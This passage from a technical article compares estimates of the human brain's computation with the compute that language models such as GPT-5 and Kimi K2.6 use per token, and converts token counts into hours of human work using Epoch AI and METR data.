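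This would mean that the brain uses about 1,000 synapses for each bit it has learned. Duplication may explain part of this, because each patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for itself, while a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes had no explanation as clear for most of the rest. He suggested that a fact involved in 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses, because synapses compute as well as store information.

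One commenter objected that the estimate assumes its conclusion. It takes for granted that a 2022 language model already held everything a person needs for language, when the capacity required for human-level ability is the hardest part of the question. The estimate also depends heavily on the guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times more than a person. If a person knew as much as GPT-3, the same reasoning would give 1 TB for the whole cortex. That is too much for one RTX 4090, but it would fit on four Rubins and is a hundredth of the smallest synapse-based figure. The case for needing far less than 100 TB is therefore stronger than the case for 10 GB.

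In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text of those books would take up about 3 GB when compressed, possibly much more. He kept his 75% estimate, although 100 GB would not fit on an RTX 4090. It would fill about a third of a Rubin's memory.

The critic's better argument is that compressed data takes more computation to use. His example was neural networks that store a three-dimensional scene very compactly but must use all their weights to work out a single point. With a larger data structure organised like an index, a program can look up the point in a few steps. By analogy, a program that compressed the brain's 10^14 synapses into 10 GB might need far more than 10^14 FLOP/s to use them.

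Byrnes answered with another comparison to GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and abstract ideas, a thought takes 0.3 seconds, and the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, then a thought requires 3×10^12 FLOP. He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3×10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much, which suggested that the brain's extra synapses weren't saving any computation. The critic recalculated the GPT-3 figure as about 8×10^11 FLOP and allowed that the brain might run at 10^13 FLOP/s, which makes the two roughly equal. The critic is right that Byrnes's GPT-3 figure is too low, since at two operations per weight, a forward pass alone through the model's 175 billion weights takes 3.5×10^11 FLOP. Neither version shows the large saving expected from the compression argument, but GPT-3 was also much less capable than a person, so the comparison is weak evidence about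 what human-level thought requires.

Learning is the main reason to doubt that a compressed brain would be good enough. Large networks tend to learn better than small ones, even when engineers can later compress the result. Byrnes came to accept that spare capacity matters for this reason, and suggested that a learner has to track a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He still thinks that fewer than 1% of spikes through synapses serve this purpose, and that a compact store could handle the rest. If he is wrong, a machine might need only one chip to use what an adult knows but many more to keep learning as an adult does.

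### Sharing weights among brain-like AIs

If brain-like AIs need weights on the scale of the brain's synapses, running many copies together could still greatly reduce the number of chips needed per copy. Cannell thinks human-level AI will probably need about 100 trillion weights, and considers a case where each copy's private memory is 1% of the total. At one byte per weight, that is about 100 TB of shared weights and 1 TB per copy. A single copy would need about 350 Rubins. A group of 400 would need 500 TB, or about 1,740 Rubins, between four and five per copy.

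The saving in storage depends on the copies having the same weights. If each of the 400 copies learned from its own experience by changing weights throughout its network, each would need its own 100 TB, and the group would need about 139,000 Rubins. The chips also could no longer read each weight once and use it for all 400 copies.

Other ways to learn need fewer resources, but each has a drawback. Each copy could store a small set of changes to the common weights, which limits how much it can change. Alternatively, a central server could average the changes from all the copies and send the result back to them. This keeps the weights identical and lets every copy learn from the others' experience, but no copy can specialize in a way that makes the others worse at their own tasks. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* distinguished between copies that train on samples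 of the same data, as parallel copies do in ordinary training, and copies that learn different kinds of task. Averaging works much better for copies that train on the same data.

The weights could also stay fixed while each AI kept its experience in private memory, as a language model does with a long conversation. Cannell notes that the AI then has more to read at each successive step, so the total resources needed to run it grow with the square of the time it has been working, whereas those a person needs grow only in proportion to time.

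Batching also saves less bandwidth in a network that spikes like a brain. A given synapse is active in only about one step out of 1,000, so if 400 copies process different inputs together, an average of 0.4 copies would need its weight in any one step. Most reads would therefore serve a single copy, though the group would still save on storage. A dense network gets the full benefit because every copy uses every weight at every step.

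### Traversed edges per second

Some researchers have tried to compare brains and computers by how fast they move information rather than how much arithmetic they do. Carlsmith lists communication as a possible basis for brain estimates but did not vet any estimates based on it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The test times how quickly a computer can follow links outward from a starting point in a huge random network. This involves little arithmetic, but the computer must keep fetching data from scattered places in its memory or from other processors.

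In the brain, the links are synapses, and a spike traverses a synapse each time it arrives at one. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by the average firing rate to get 0.18×10^14 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. This falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15, but it isn't independent evidence about how active the brain is, because it is essentially his count of spikes through synapses. It is useful because it can be compared with a rate that engineers have measured on real machines, without assuming how many FLOP a spike is worth.

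The best computer in the November 2014 rankings, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3×10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's range. AI Impacts calculated that matching the brain's TEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. Its best guess was that the cost would fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, based on an uncertain estimate that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years.

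The test is only a rough match for the brain. Its largest network had 20 times as many points as the brain has neurons, but each point averaged only 32 links, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron, so the brain has at least five times as many links in total. But the test's links are random, which makes them especially hard to follow, while many of the brain's connections may be local.

TEPS is most informative about a program that follows individual spikes through a copy of the brain's wiring. It is much less informative about a language model, which reads its weights in long, predictable sequences and so can use most of a chip's memory bandwidth.

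## How much compute a language model uses per token

Engineers can count a language model's operations from its design, so its compute is much easier to estimate than a brain's. The usual unit is FLOP per token. A token is the piece of text a model reads or writes in one step, on average about three quarters of an English word. The large open models of 2026 use between 6×10^10 and 2×10^11 FLOP per token, not counting the extra operations for long texts. A company can need many times that much chip capacity to produce each token.

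### Two operations per weight

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the list by matrices of weights, also called parameters. Each weight takes part in one multiply-add, or two operations, so a matrix with a million weights takes two million FLOP. Over all the matrices, this gives:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N

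A language model needs about two FLOP per token for each weight it uses. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion weights for every token, so it needed about 3.5×10^11 FLOP per token. This estimate leaves out smaller operations, such as rescaling the numbers between layers.

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) compares parameters with FLOP for many networks. The correlation was 0.994 for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but only 0.772 for networks that recognise images. An image network applies the same weights at many positions, so a larger picture takes more computation without any extra weights. The paper counts a multiply-add as two operations, as chip makers do. Counting it as one halves the FLOP per token, so dividing a chip's advertised rate by that figure would give twice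 the correct number of tokens per second.

Most large models no longer use every weight for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. N in the formula is then the number of active parameters, the weights used to process one token.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how large the difference can be. Its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists 61 layers, all but one of which contain 384 experts. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or 44 million weights in total, so all the experts together have about 1 trillion, nearly the whole model. In each of these layers, a token goes through eight chosen experts and one that all tokens share, which comes to 24 billion weights across these layers. The other 8 billion active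 weights are mostly in the attention part of each layer, described below. With 32 billion active parameters, K2.6 needs 6.4×10^10 FLOP per token, less than a fifth of GPT-3's figure, although it has almost six times as many weights.

This design saves arithmetic but not storage, since the model may use any of the experts for the next token. At 4 bits per weight, K2.6 takes up 500 GB. Weights that are idle for one token hold knowledge that the model uses for others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts and found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predicted its score better than its active parameters did.

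### The attention term

The meaning of a token depends on the text before it, so each layer also has an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each earlier token, the model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's own list, the query, by each key to get a relevance score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. If a key has d_k numbers and a value has d_v, each earlier token requires d_k + d_v multiply-adds in every head of every layer:

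attention FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (d_k + d_v) × heads × layers × tokens of context

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses this formula in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

Attention added only about 3% to GPT-3's FLOP per token, even at the model's maximum input of 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 had 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, and each head used keys and values of 128 numbers.

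The 2N rule is a good estimate for short texts but seriously underestimates compute for long ones, because it counts only the weights and attention adds compute for each token of context. K2.6 has 64 heads, 61 layers and 128 numbers per key and value, so it does about 2 million FLOP of attention per token of context. At 8,000 tokens of context, that adds 1.6×10^10 FLOP, a quarter of what the weights require. Attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights at 32,000 tokens, and eight times as much at the model's limit of 256,000.

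Full attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the compute it needs for a whole text grows with the square of the text's length. To reduce this, Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, uses full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The rest use linear attention, whose compute per token stays the same however long the text is.

Closed models' attention methods aren't public, but outsiders can infer something about them from response times. Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and measured the delay before the first word of the answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, adding 10,000 tokens increased the delay by 0.14 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and by 0.32 seconds for a prompt of a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 0.13 seconds at both lengths. GPT-6 Astra's delay curved upward like GPT-5.6's,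 probably because OpenAI's models rely much more on full attention than Anthropic's do. A per-token compute figure for one company's models may therefore be a poor guide to another's when the context is long.

### Figures for particular models

The table gives the 2N figure for several models, without attention.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
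| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.5×10^11 | Published |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Undisclosed | 50–300 billion | 1–6×10^11 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4×10^10 | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8×10^10 | Published |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1×10^11 | Published |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | None |

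The GPT-5 estimate comes from Epoch AI's work on how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It spans a sixfold range because OpenAI has revealed so little. The DeepSeek figures are from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Kimi K3 is probably the best published guide to how much compute a frontier model uses per token. On the benchmarks in its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, it is close to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two of the leading closed models of mid-2026. Outside estimates of a model's active parameters can be unreliable. After Moonshot announced K3 but before it released the weights, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the actual 104 billion.

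There are only guesses about how much compute the newest closed models use per token. APXML's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's size and architecture as undisclosed. Before the model's release, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeated a rumour that it had 10 trillion total parameters.

Researchers have tried to estimate the sizes of closed models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used GPT-4o's speed and price to guess that it had about 200 billion parameters, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Li used factual knowledge instead, because a model can only store a few bits of it per parameter. He scored 93 open models of known size on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, and used the relationship between score and size to estimate the sizes of closed models. He puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion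 total parameters and Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion, with an error of around a factor of three in either direction.

These figures are less certain than that margin suggests. An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran that version's analysis and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion. They took this as a sign of how sensitive the method was, not as the model's true size. The revised paper uses different scoring but still gives Claude Opus 4.8 about a fifth as many parameters as Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

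FLOP per token depends on a model's active parameters, so even an accurate count of its total parameters wouldn't be enough to calculate it. The three open mixture-of-experts models in the table activate 3.1% to 3.7% of their weights. If GPT-5.5 activates a similar share, the estimates of 1.5 and 4.7 trillion total parameters would imply about 1×10^11 and 3×10^11 FLOP per token. The rumoured 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra would imply 6×10^11 to 7×10^11. A reasonable guess for the frontier models of late 2026 is therefore 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. This assumes that closed models are about as sparse as open ones, which nobody outside the companies can check.

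### Serving Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

Dividing a chip's peak rate by the FLOP per token gives far more tokens per second than the chip can produce. A GB200 rack has 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and a peak of 720 petaFLOP/s at FP4. At 6.4×10^10 FLOP per token, it would produce 11 million tokens per second, but Epoch AI's more careful estimate is 400,000.

The estimate is for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, roughly the length of an ordinary query. Each user must receive at least 35 tokens per second. The weights are stored as 4-bit numbers, and the rack has 13.4 TB of memory and can move 576 TB per second. As in the earlier calculation for Rubin, each step takes as long as the slower of computing and moving data.

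The model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so it reads the weights only once for thousands of tokens. The computation takes about 1 millisecond per request, while moving the 500 GB of weights takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch of requests, so computation limits the speed of prefill when the batch has more than a request or two. The model also stores the input tokens' keys and values in the KV cache, which takes up about 280 megabytes per request.

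In the second stage, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the rack reads all the weights at each step. Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds over 1,000 steps, however many requests share the batch. The rack also reads every user's KV cache at each step, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per request over the whole answer. Computing takes only about 0.3 milliseconds per request, so decode is limited by bandwidth.

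K2.6 uses extra arithmetic in attention to save memory bandwidth. It stores keys and values in compressed form and, during decode, computes attention directly on the compressed lists. Each head then works with lists of 512 numbers instead of 128, so attention takes about four times as much arithmetic. But the compressed cache is much smaller to read, and the rack's arithmetic units would otherwise be partly idle.

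Two techniques use the idle hardware better:

- Chunked prefill runs the prefill of new requests at the same time as the decode of earlier ones. Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs bandwidth, so they can overlap.
- Speculative decoding has a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks the guesses in a single step and keeps the ones that match its own choices, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that it triples the speed of decode at a given batch size and raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

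With chunked prefill alone, a batch of B requests takes 1.5B milliseconds for computing or 869 + 0.5B milliseconds for moving data, whichever is longer. The two are equal at 869 requests. Beyond that, computing is the limit, and a larger batch makes each user wait longer without producing more tokens per second. The ceiling is 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 tokens per second. This assumes that decoding takes 0.5 milliseconds of computing per request. Epoch AI first calculates 0.3 milliseconds, which would raise the ceiling to 770,000. The full model, which adds details about how the two stages overlap, gives 610,000 in one part of the article and 640,000 in another.

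These rates assume perfect hardware and software. To correct for that, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The best fit was a compute efficiency of 65% and a bandwidth efficiency of 30%, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because chips spend time exchanging data, which Epoch AI's performance model doesn't include separately. With these corrections, the rack produces 400,000 output tokens per second, or 63% of the uncorrected rate. That percentage is close to the compute efficiency, which suggests that arithmetic is still the main limit at this request length.

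The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, since the fastest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. The uncorrected model overestimated the test runs' performance by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. A real rack could easily do worse than 400,000, though better software could raise the figure.

### Arithmetic performed and capacity occupied

A rack with a peak of 7.2×10^17 FLOP/s that generates 4×10^5 tokens per second has 1.8×10^12 FLOP of peak capacity for each output token. That is 28 times the 6.4×10^10 FLOP given by the 2N rule.

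Most of this gap is arithmetic that the simple figure leaves out. For each output token, the model also reads eight input tokens. Each input token takes 6.4×10^10 FLOP for the weights and, with an average of 4,000 tokens before it, 0.8×10^10 for attention, so eight take 5.8×10^11. The output token takes 1.3×10^11, about half of it for attention in the compressed form. In total, the rack performs about 7×10^11 FLOP per output token and uses 2.5 times that much capacity.

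The rest of the gap is capacity that does no useful arithmetic. Compute efficiency is 65%, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Attention also runs on 8-bit numbers, at half the rack's 4-bit rate, so each of those operations uses twice as much of the peak capacity as a 4-bit operation.

The rack's utilization, the share of its peak capacity that does useful work, is therefore about 40%, which is high. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5% to 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, partly based on estimates for two open models. At those rates, each token occupied 3 to 20 times as much capacity as its arithmetic required.

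Longer prompts greatly increase the capacity needed per output token. Epoch AI estimated the total token output of the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 for three request lengths. The last column below is the racks' combined peak of 4.2×10^22 FLOP/s divided by each total. The value in the first row is slightly above 1.8×10^12 because the GB300 has more FP4 throughput than the GB200 but no more bandwidth.

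| Input and output tokens | FLOP by the 2N rule, output token only | All arithmetic per output token | Peak capacity per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 6.4×10^10 | 7×10^11 | 2.1×10^12 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6.4×10^10 | 2.5×10^12 | 7×10^12 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 6.4×10^10 | 2.6×10^13 | 8.4×10^13 |

With 128,000 input tokens, an output token occupies 1,300 times the capacity that the 2N rule gives. The increase comes almost entirely from reading the prompt, since the capacity occupied stays close to three times the total arithmetic throughout. There are 128 input tokens for each output token, and each input token requires more attention computation than it would in a short prompt.

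This matters most for AI agents, which build up a long context as they work through long tasks. But the company running an agent can keep the KV cache from one step to the next, so the agent doesn't normally read its whole history from scratch for every 1,000 tokens it writes, although these figures assume it does. Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5 reflect the saving, at $0.50 per million tokens of cached input compared with $6.25 for new input that it adds to the cache.

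Caching removes most of the arithmetic, but the chips still have to read the cache from memory. For K2.6, a cache of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 GB, and the rack has to read all of it at each decoding step. At 30% of peak bandwidth, this takes 26 microseconds, in which the rack could perform 1.9×10^13 FLOP. Generating a token takes only 1.1×10^12 FLOP, so each token occupies 17 times as much capacity as its arithmetic requires. If speculative decoding yields three tokens each time the cache is read, the ratio falls to about six. A long-running agent with a good cache is therefore much cheaper to run than the last row of the table implies, but it uses the chips' arithmetic capacity less efficiently.

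### Why the comparison with a brain needs a rate

FLOP per token is an amount of computation, and the brain range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a rate. Neither is larger than the other until someone chooses how many tokens per second to compare with one brain:

FLOP/s = FLOP per token × tokens per second

At one token per second, K2.6's weights require 6.4×10^10 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the bottom of the brain range. To reach the midpoint of 10^15 FLOP/s, the model would have to process about 16,000 tokens per second. The same model can be above or below any brain estimate depending on how many tokens it processes per second, so it is misleading to call a model "smaller than a brain" because its FLOP per token is a smaller number than the brain's FLOP/s.

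The result also depends on what the FLOP per token includes. At 35 output tokens per second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's serving model, one user of K2.6 accounts for:

- 2.2×10^12 FLOP/s by the 2N rule for output tokens alone
- 2.5×10^13 FLOP/s with attention and 8,000-token prompts
- 6.3×10^13 FLOP/s of the rack's peak capacity

The first figure is below the brain range, and the other two are inside it, near the bottom. The total arithmetic is the fairest of the three to compare with Carlsmith's estimate, because his range also counts only arithmetic. The capacity occupied is the right figure for working out how many chips a company needs.

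## Converting tokens into hours of human work

Researchers have two main ways to choose a human-equivalent rate, the number of tokens per second that counts as one person working. Some match the speed at which people type, read or think in words, which gives roughly 1 to 10 tokens per second. Others count the tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person an hour, which gives about 28 to 280 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's computation falls below the range of brain estimates at the word-based rates, and mostly in the lower part of that range at the task-based rates.

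### Matching the speed of words

People type at about 52 words a minute on average and read at about 238. At three quarters of a word per token, those speeds are 1.2 and 5.3 tokens per second.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a rate near the low end. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. He had a person's internal monologue in mind and called the number a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. Tom Davidson, who studied AI progress at Open Philanthropy, used 10 tokens per second, meant as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. (He also described it as ten words per second, which would be 13 tokens.)

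Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, because people think much more than they say or write. That is 8.4 tokens per second, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

All these rates assume that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought. A model writing 8.4 tokens per second may match the speed of someone's inner speech but get much less done in an hour, or it may get more done. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

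### Counting the tokens a task takes

Task rates avoid this assumption by starting from finished work. Epoch AI's figures rely on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by their average time. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. For GPT-5, this was 2 hours 17 minutes.

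Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. This is 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the person would get through in that hour at 380 words a minute. At the same rate, an eight-hour day of human work would take GPT-5 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

These figures divide the model's tokens by the time a person would take. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so their token rate while running is higher. The slower average is the right one to compare with Carlsmith's brain estimate, which is for a system that produces the same output as a person in the same time.

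The hours in a task rate come from METR's professionals, who don't know the project beforehand and so work like new hires or freelance contractors. Someone familiar with the code would often be faster. If that person needed only 20 minutes for a one-hour task, replacing an hour of their work would take three times as many tokens as replacing an hour of a newcomer's work.

The task times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical spread between people would change models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would change tokens per human hour by about the same factor.

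Failed attempts raise the cost of finished work. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures use as many tokens as its successes, each success takes an average of twice as many tokens as one attempt. Trying again doesn't always help. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

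Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the systems, but beyond that difficulty rose steadily with length. Fithian measured success rather than tokens, but the result is a reason not to assume that an eight-hour task takes eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A long task may need more planning, checking and backtracking.

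Later models may also use a different number of tokens per human hour. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, and found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. Five million tokens over the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would be 1.9 million per human hour, nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. But a token budget is a limit rather than a measure of typical use, and METR warns that comparing token counts across models can be misleading because of differences in software.

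### GPT-5 against the brain range

Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 1×10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token, by each human-equivalent rate gives:

| Basis of the rate | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | GPT-5's FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.2 | 4,200 | 1.2×10^11 to 7×10^11 |
| Thinking (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 6,000 | 1.7×10^11 to 10^12 |
| Reading | 5.3 | 19,000 | 5×10^11 to 3×10^12 |
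| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 8.4 | 30,000 | 8×10^11 to 5×10^12 |
| Writing, speaking and thinking (Davidson) | 10 | 36,000 | 10^12 to 6×10^12 |
| Software tasks | 28 to 280 | 100,000 to 1 million | 3×10^12 to 1.7×10^14 |

At every word rate considered here, GPT-5 needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range of brain estimates. At Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, it needs about 10^12 to 5×10^12 FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the brain range's midpoint of 10^15 FLOP/s.

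The task rates overlap the lower part of the brain range. GPT-5 needs at most about a sixth of that range's midpoint, assuming both the largest plausible model and the largest number of tokens.

These figures count only useful arithmetic. GPT-5 occupied an estimated 3 to 20 times as much chip capacity. Counting that capacity raises the result to between 3×10^12 and 10^14 FLOP/s at Epoch AI's thinking speed, and to between 9×10^12 and 3×10^15 FLOP/s at the task rates. By this measure GPT-5 can exceed the midpoint of the brain range, but useful arithmetic is the fairer comparison with Carlsmith's estimate.

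### Counting what the model reads

An agent reads instructions, files and the results of its own actions, and usually reads far more than it writes. Epoch AI priced GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens as output. If those tokens are all output, the table omits the computation used for reading.

Kimi K2.6 is a useful stand-in for GPT-5 because its design is public and it scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The next table is based on a guess that K2.6 would write as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did. It includes prompts of 25,000 tokens because coding agents read about that many per request on average.

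| What the figure counts, for K2.6 | FLOP/s at 8.4 output tokens per second | FLOP/s at 28 to 280 output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, for output tokens only | 5×10^11 | 1.8×10^12 to 1.8×10^13 |
| All arithmetic, 8,000 input tokens per 1,000 output | 6×10^12 | 1.9×10^13 to 1.9×10^14 |
| All arithmetic, 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 output | 2×10^13 | 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 |
| Capacity occupied, 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 output | 6×10^13 | 1.9×10^14 to 1.9×10^15 |

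When K2.6 reads 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 it writes, it does about 40 times as much arithmetic as an estimate based on output tokens alone would give. Counting the input tokens moves the whole task-based estimate into the range of brain FLOP/s estimates, but below the midpoint. Even the estimate based on the word rate then falls inside that range.

These totals are probably too high for an agent, because they ignore the savings from caching. The token counts for the tasks may also already include input. METR's software used more tokens per action with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it could no longer request several responses at once. It presumably had to send the same prompt again for each response, which would increase the count only if the count included prompts. If the GPT-5 figures also include input, the range of 3×10^12 to 1.7×10^14 FLOP/s already covers reading, except for the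 extra attention that long contexts require.

### Token use in 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has published examples of what it spends on agents that build financial models, make charts and analyse company earnings. One reader estimated from these examples that the agents used $7 to $30 of tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to do eight hours of an analyst's work. At the firm's average price of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens per workday, mostly above the range for GPT-5.

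Almost all of these tokens are input. When SemiAnalysis uses Anthropic's coding agent, the model reads about 300 tokens for each one it writes, and at least 90% of the input comes from the cache. If the same ratio holds for the analysts' tasks, the model writes 23,000 to 100,000 tokens per workday. Aschenbrenner's rate would give 48,000, which is within this range, so his low figure is consistent with the analysts' tasks if it counts only output tokens.

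Opus 4.7's FLOP per token isn't public. Using 10^11 to 10^12, a reasonable guess for recent frontier models, the same workday gives very different results depending on which tokens count:

| Tokens counted | Tokens per second over eight hours | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.8 to 3.5 | 8×10^10 to 3.5×10^12 |
| Output and uncached input | 25 to 107 | 2.5×10^12 to 1.1×10^14 |
| Everything, including cached input | 240 to 1,040 | 2.4×10^13 to 10^15 |

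The middle row is the best estimate of the arithmetic, since a model doesn't recompute cached tokens. It is close to the task-based estimate for GPT-5. Attention to the cached text would add more arithmetic, which could be several times the middle row's estimate in a model like K2.6 with a very long context. The addition is probably smaller in Anthropic's models, which seem to rely less on full attention.

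The SemiAnalysis data come from a handful of examples that the firm chose to publish, and these tasks are probably easier to hand over to an agent than most work. An energy engineer modelling AI's electricity use had assumed about 140 million tokens per workday, but cut this to around 10 million after seeing the data. The engineer still allowed about 100 million for work that is harder to split into steps or needs more judgment.

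Large companies' usage figures are less helpful for converting tokens into hours of human work. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million per person per day, counting both input and output. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens per output token, which gives roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. SemiAnalysis's ratio of 300 to one would give only about 78,000.

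Some software engineers at Apple are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this would buy about 5 million output tokens from Opus 4.7, along with the input they require, or 25 million from K2.6. Typical use could be much lower than this limit.

OpenAI's own researchers use more tokens. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of tokens a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. At the price and mix of tokens that Epoch AI assumed for Apple, $600 would buy about 10 million output tokens. The research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

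These company figures measure how much AI people use while also working, not how many tokens it takes to replace an hour of human work. Employees may run agents on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. The 3.1 days are running time, and an agent can do much more or much less in an hour than a person. Usage is also rising too quickly to indicate a stable rate. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median output of active users in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, although the amount of work a person does in an hour can't have grown that much.

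Over the six months before OpenAI published its figures on research, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Dividing an agent's tokens by the full length of such a task counts the person's guidance as the agent's work, and so underestimates the tokens per human hour.

### What day-long software tasks imply

Models can now complete software tasks that take a person a day or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra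 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

If this kind of work required at least 10^15 FLOP/s, a model using 10^12 FLOP per token would have to process 1,000 new tokens per second, or 29 million per eight-hour workday. At 10^11 FLOP per token, it would have to process 290 million. SemiAnalysis's agents appear to process 0.7 to 3 million new tokens per workday, at least nine times fewer. The computation used for attention could close some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

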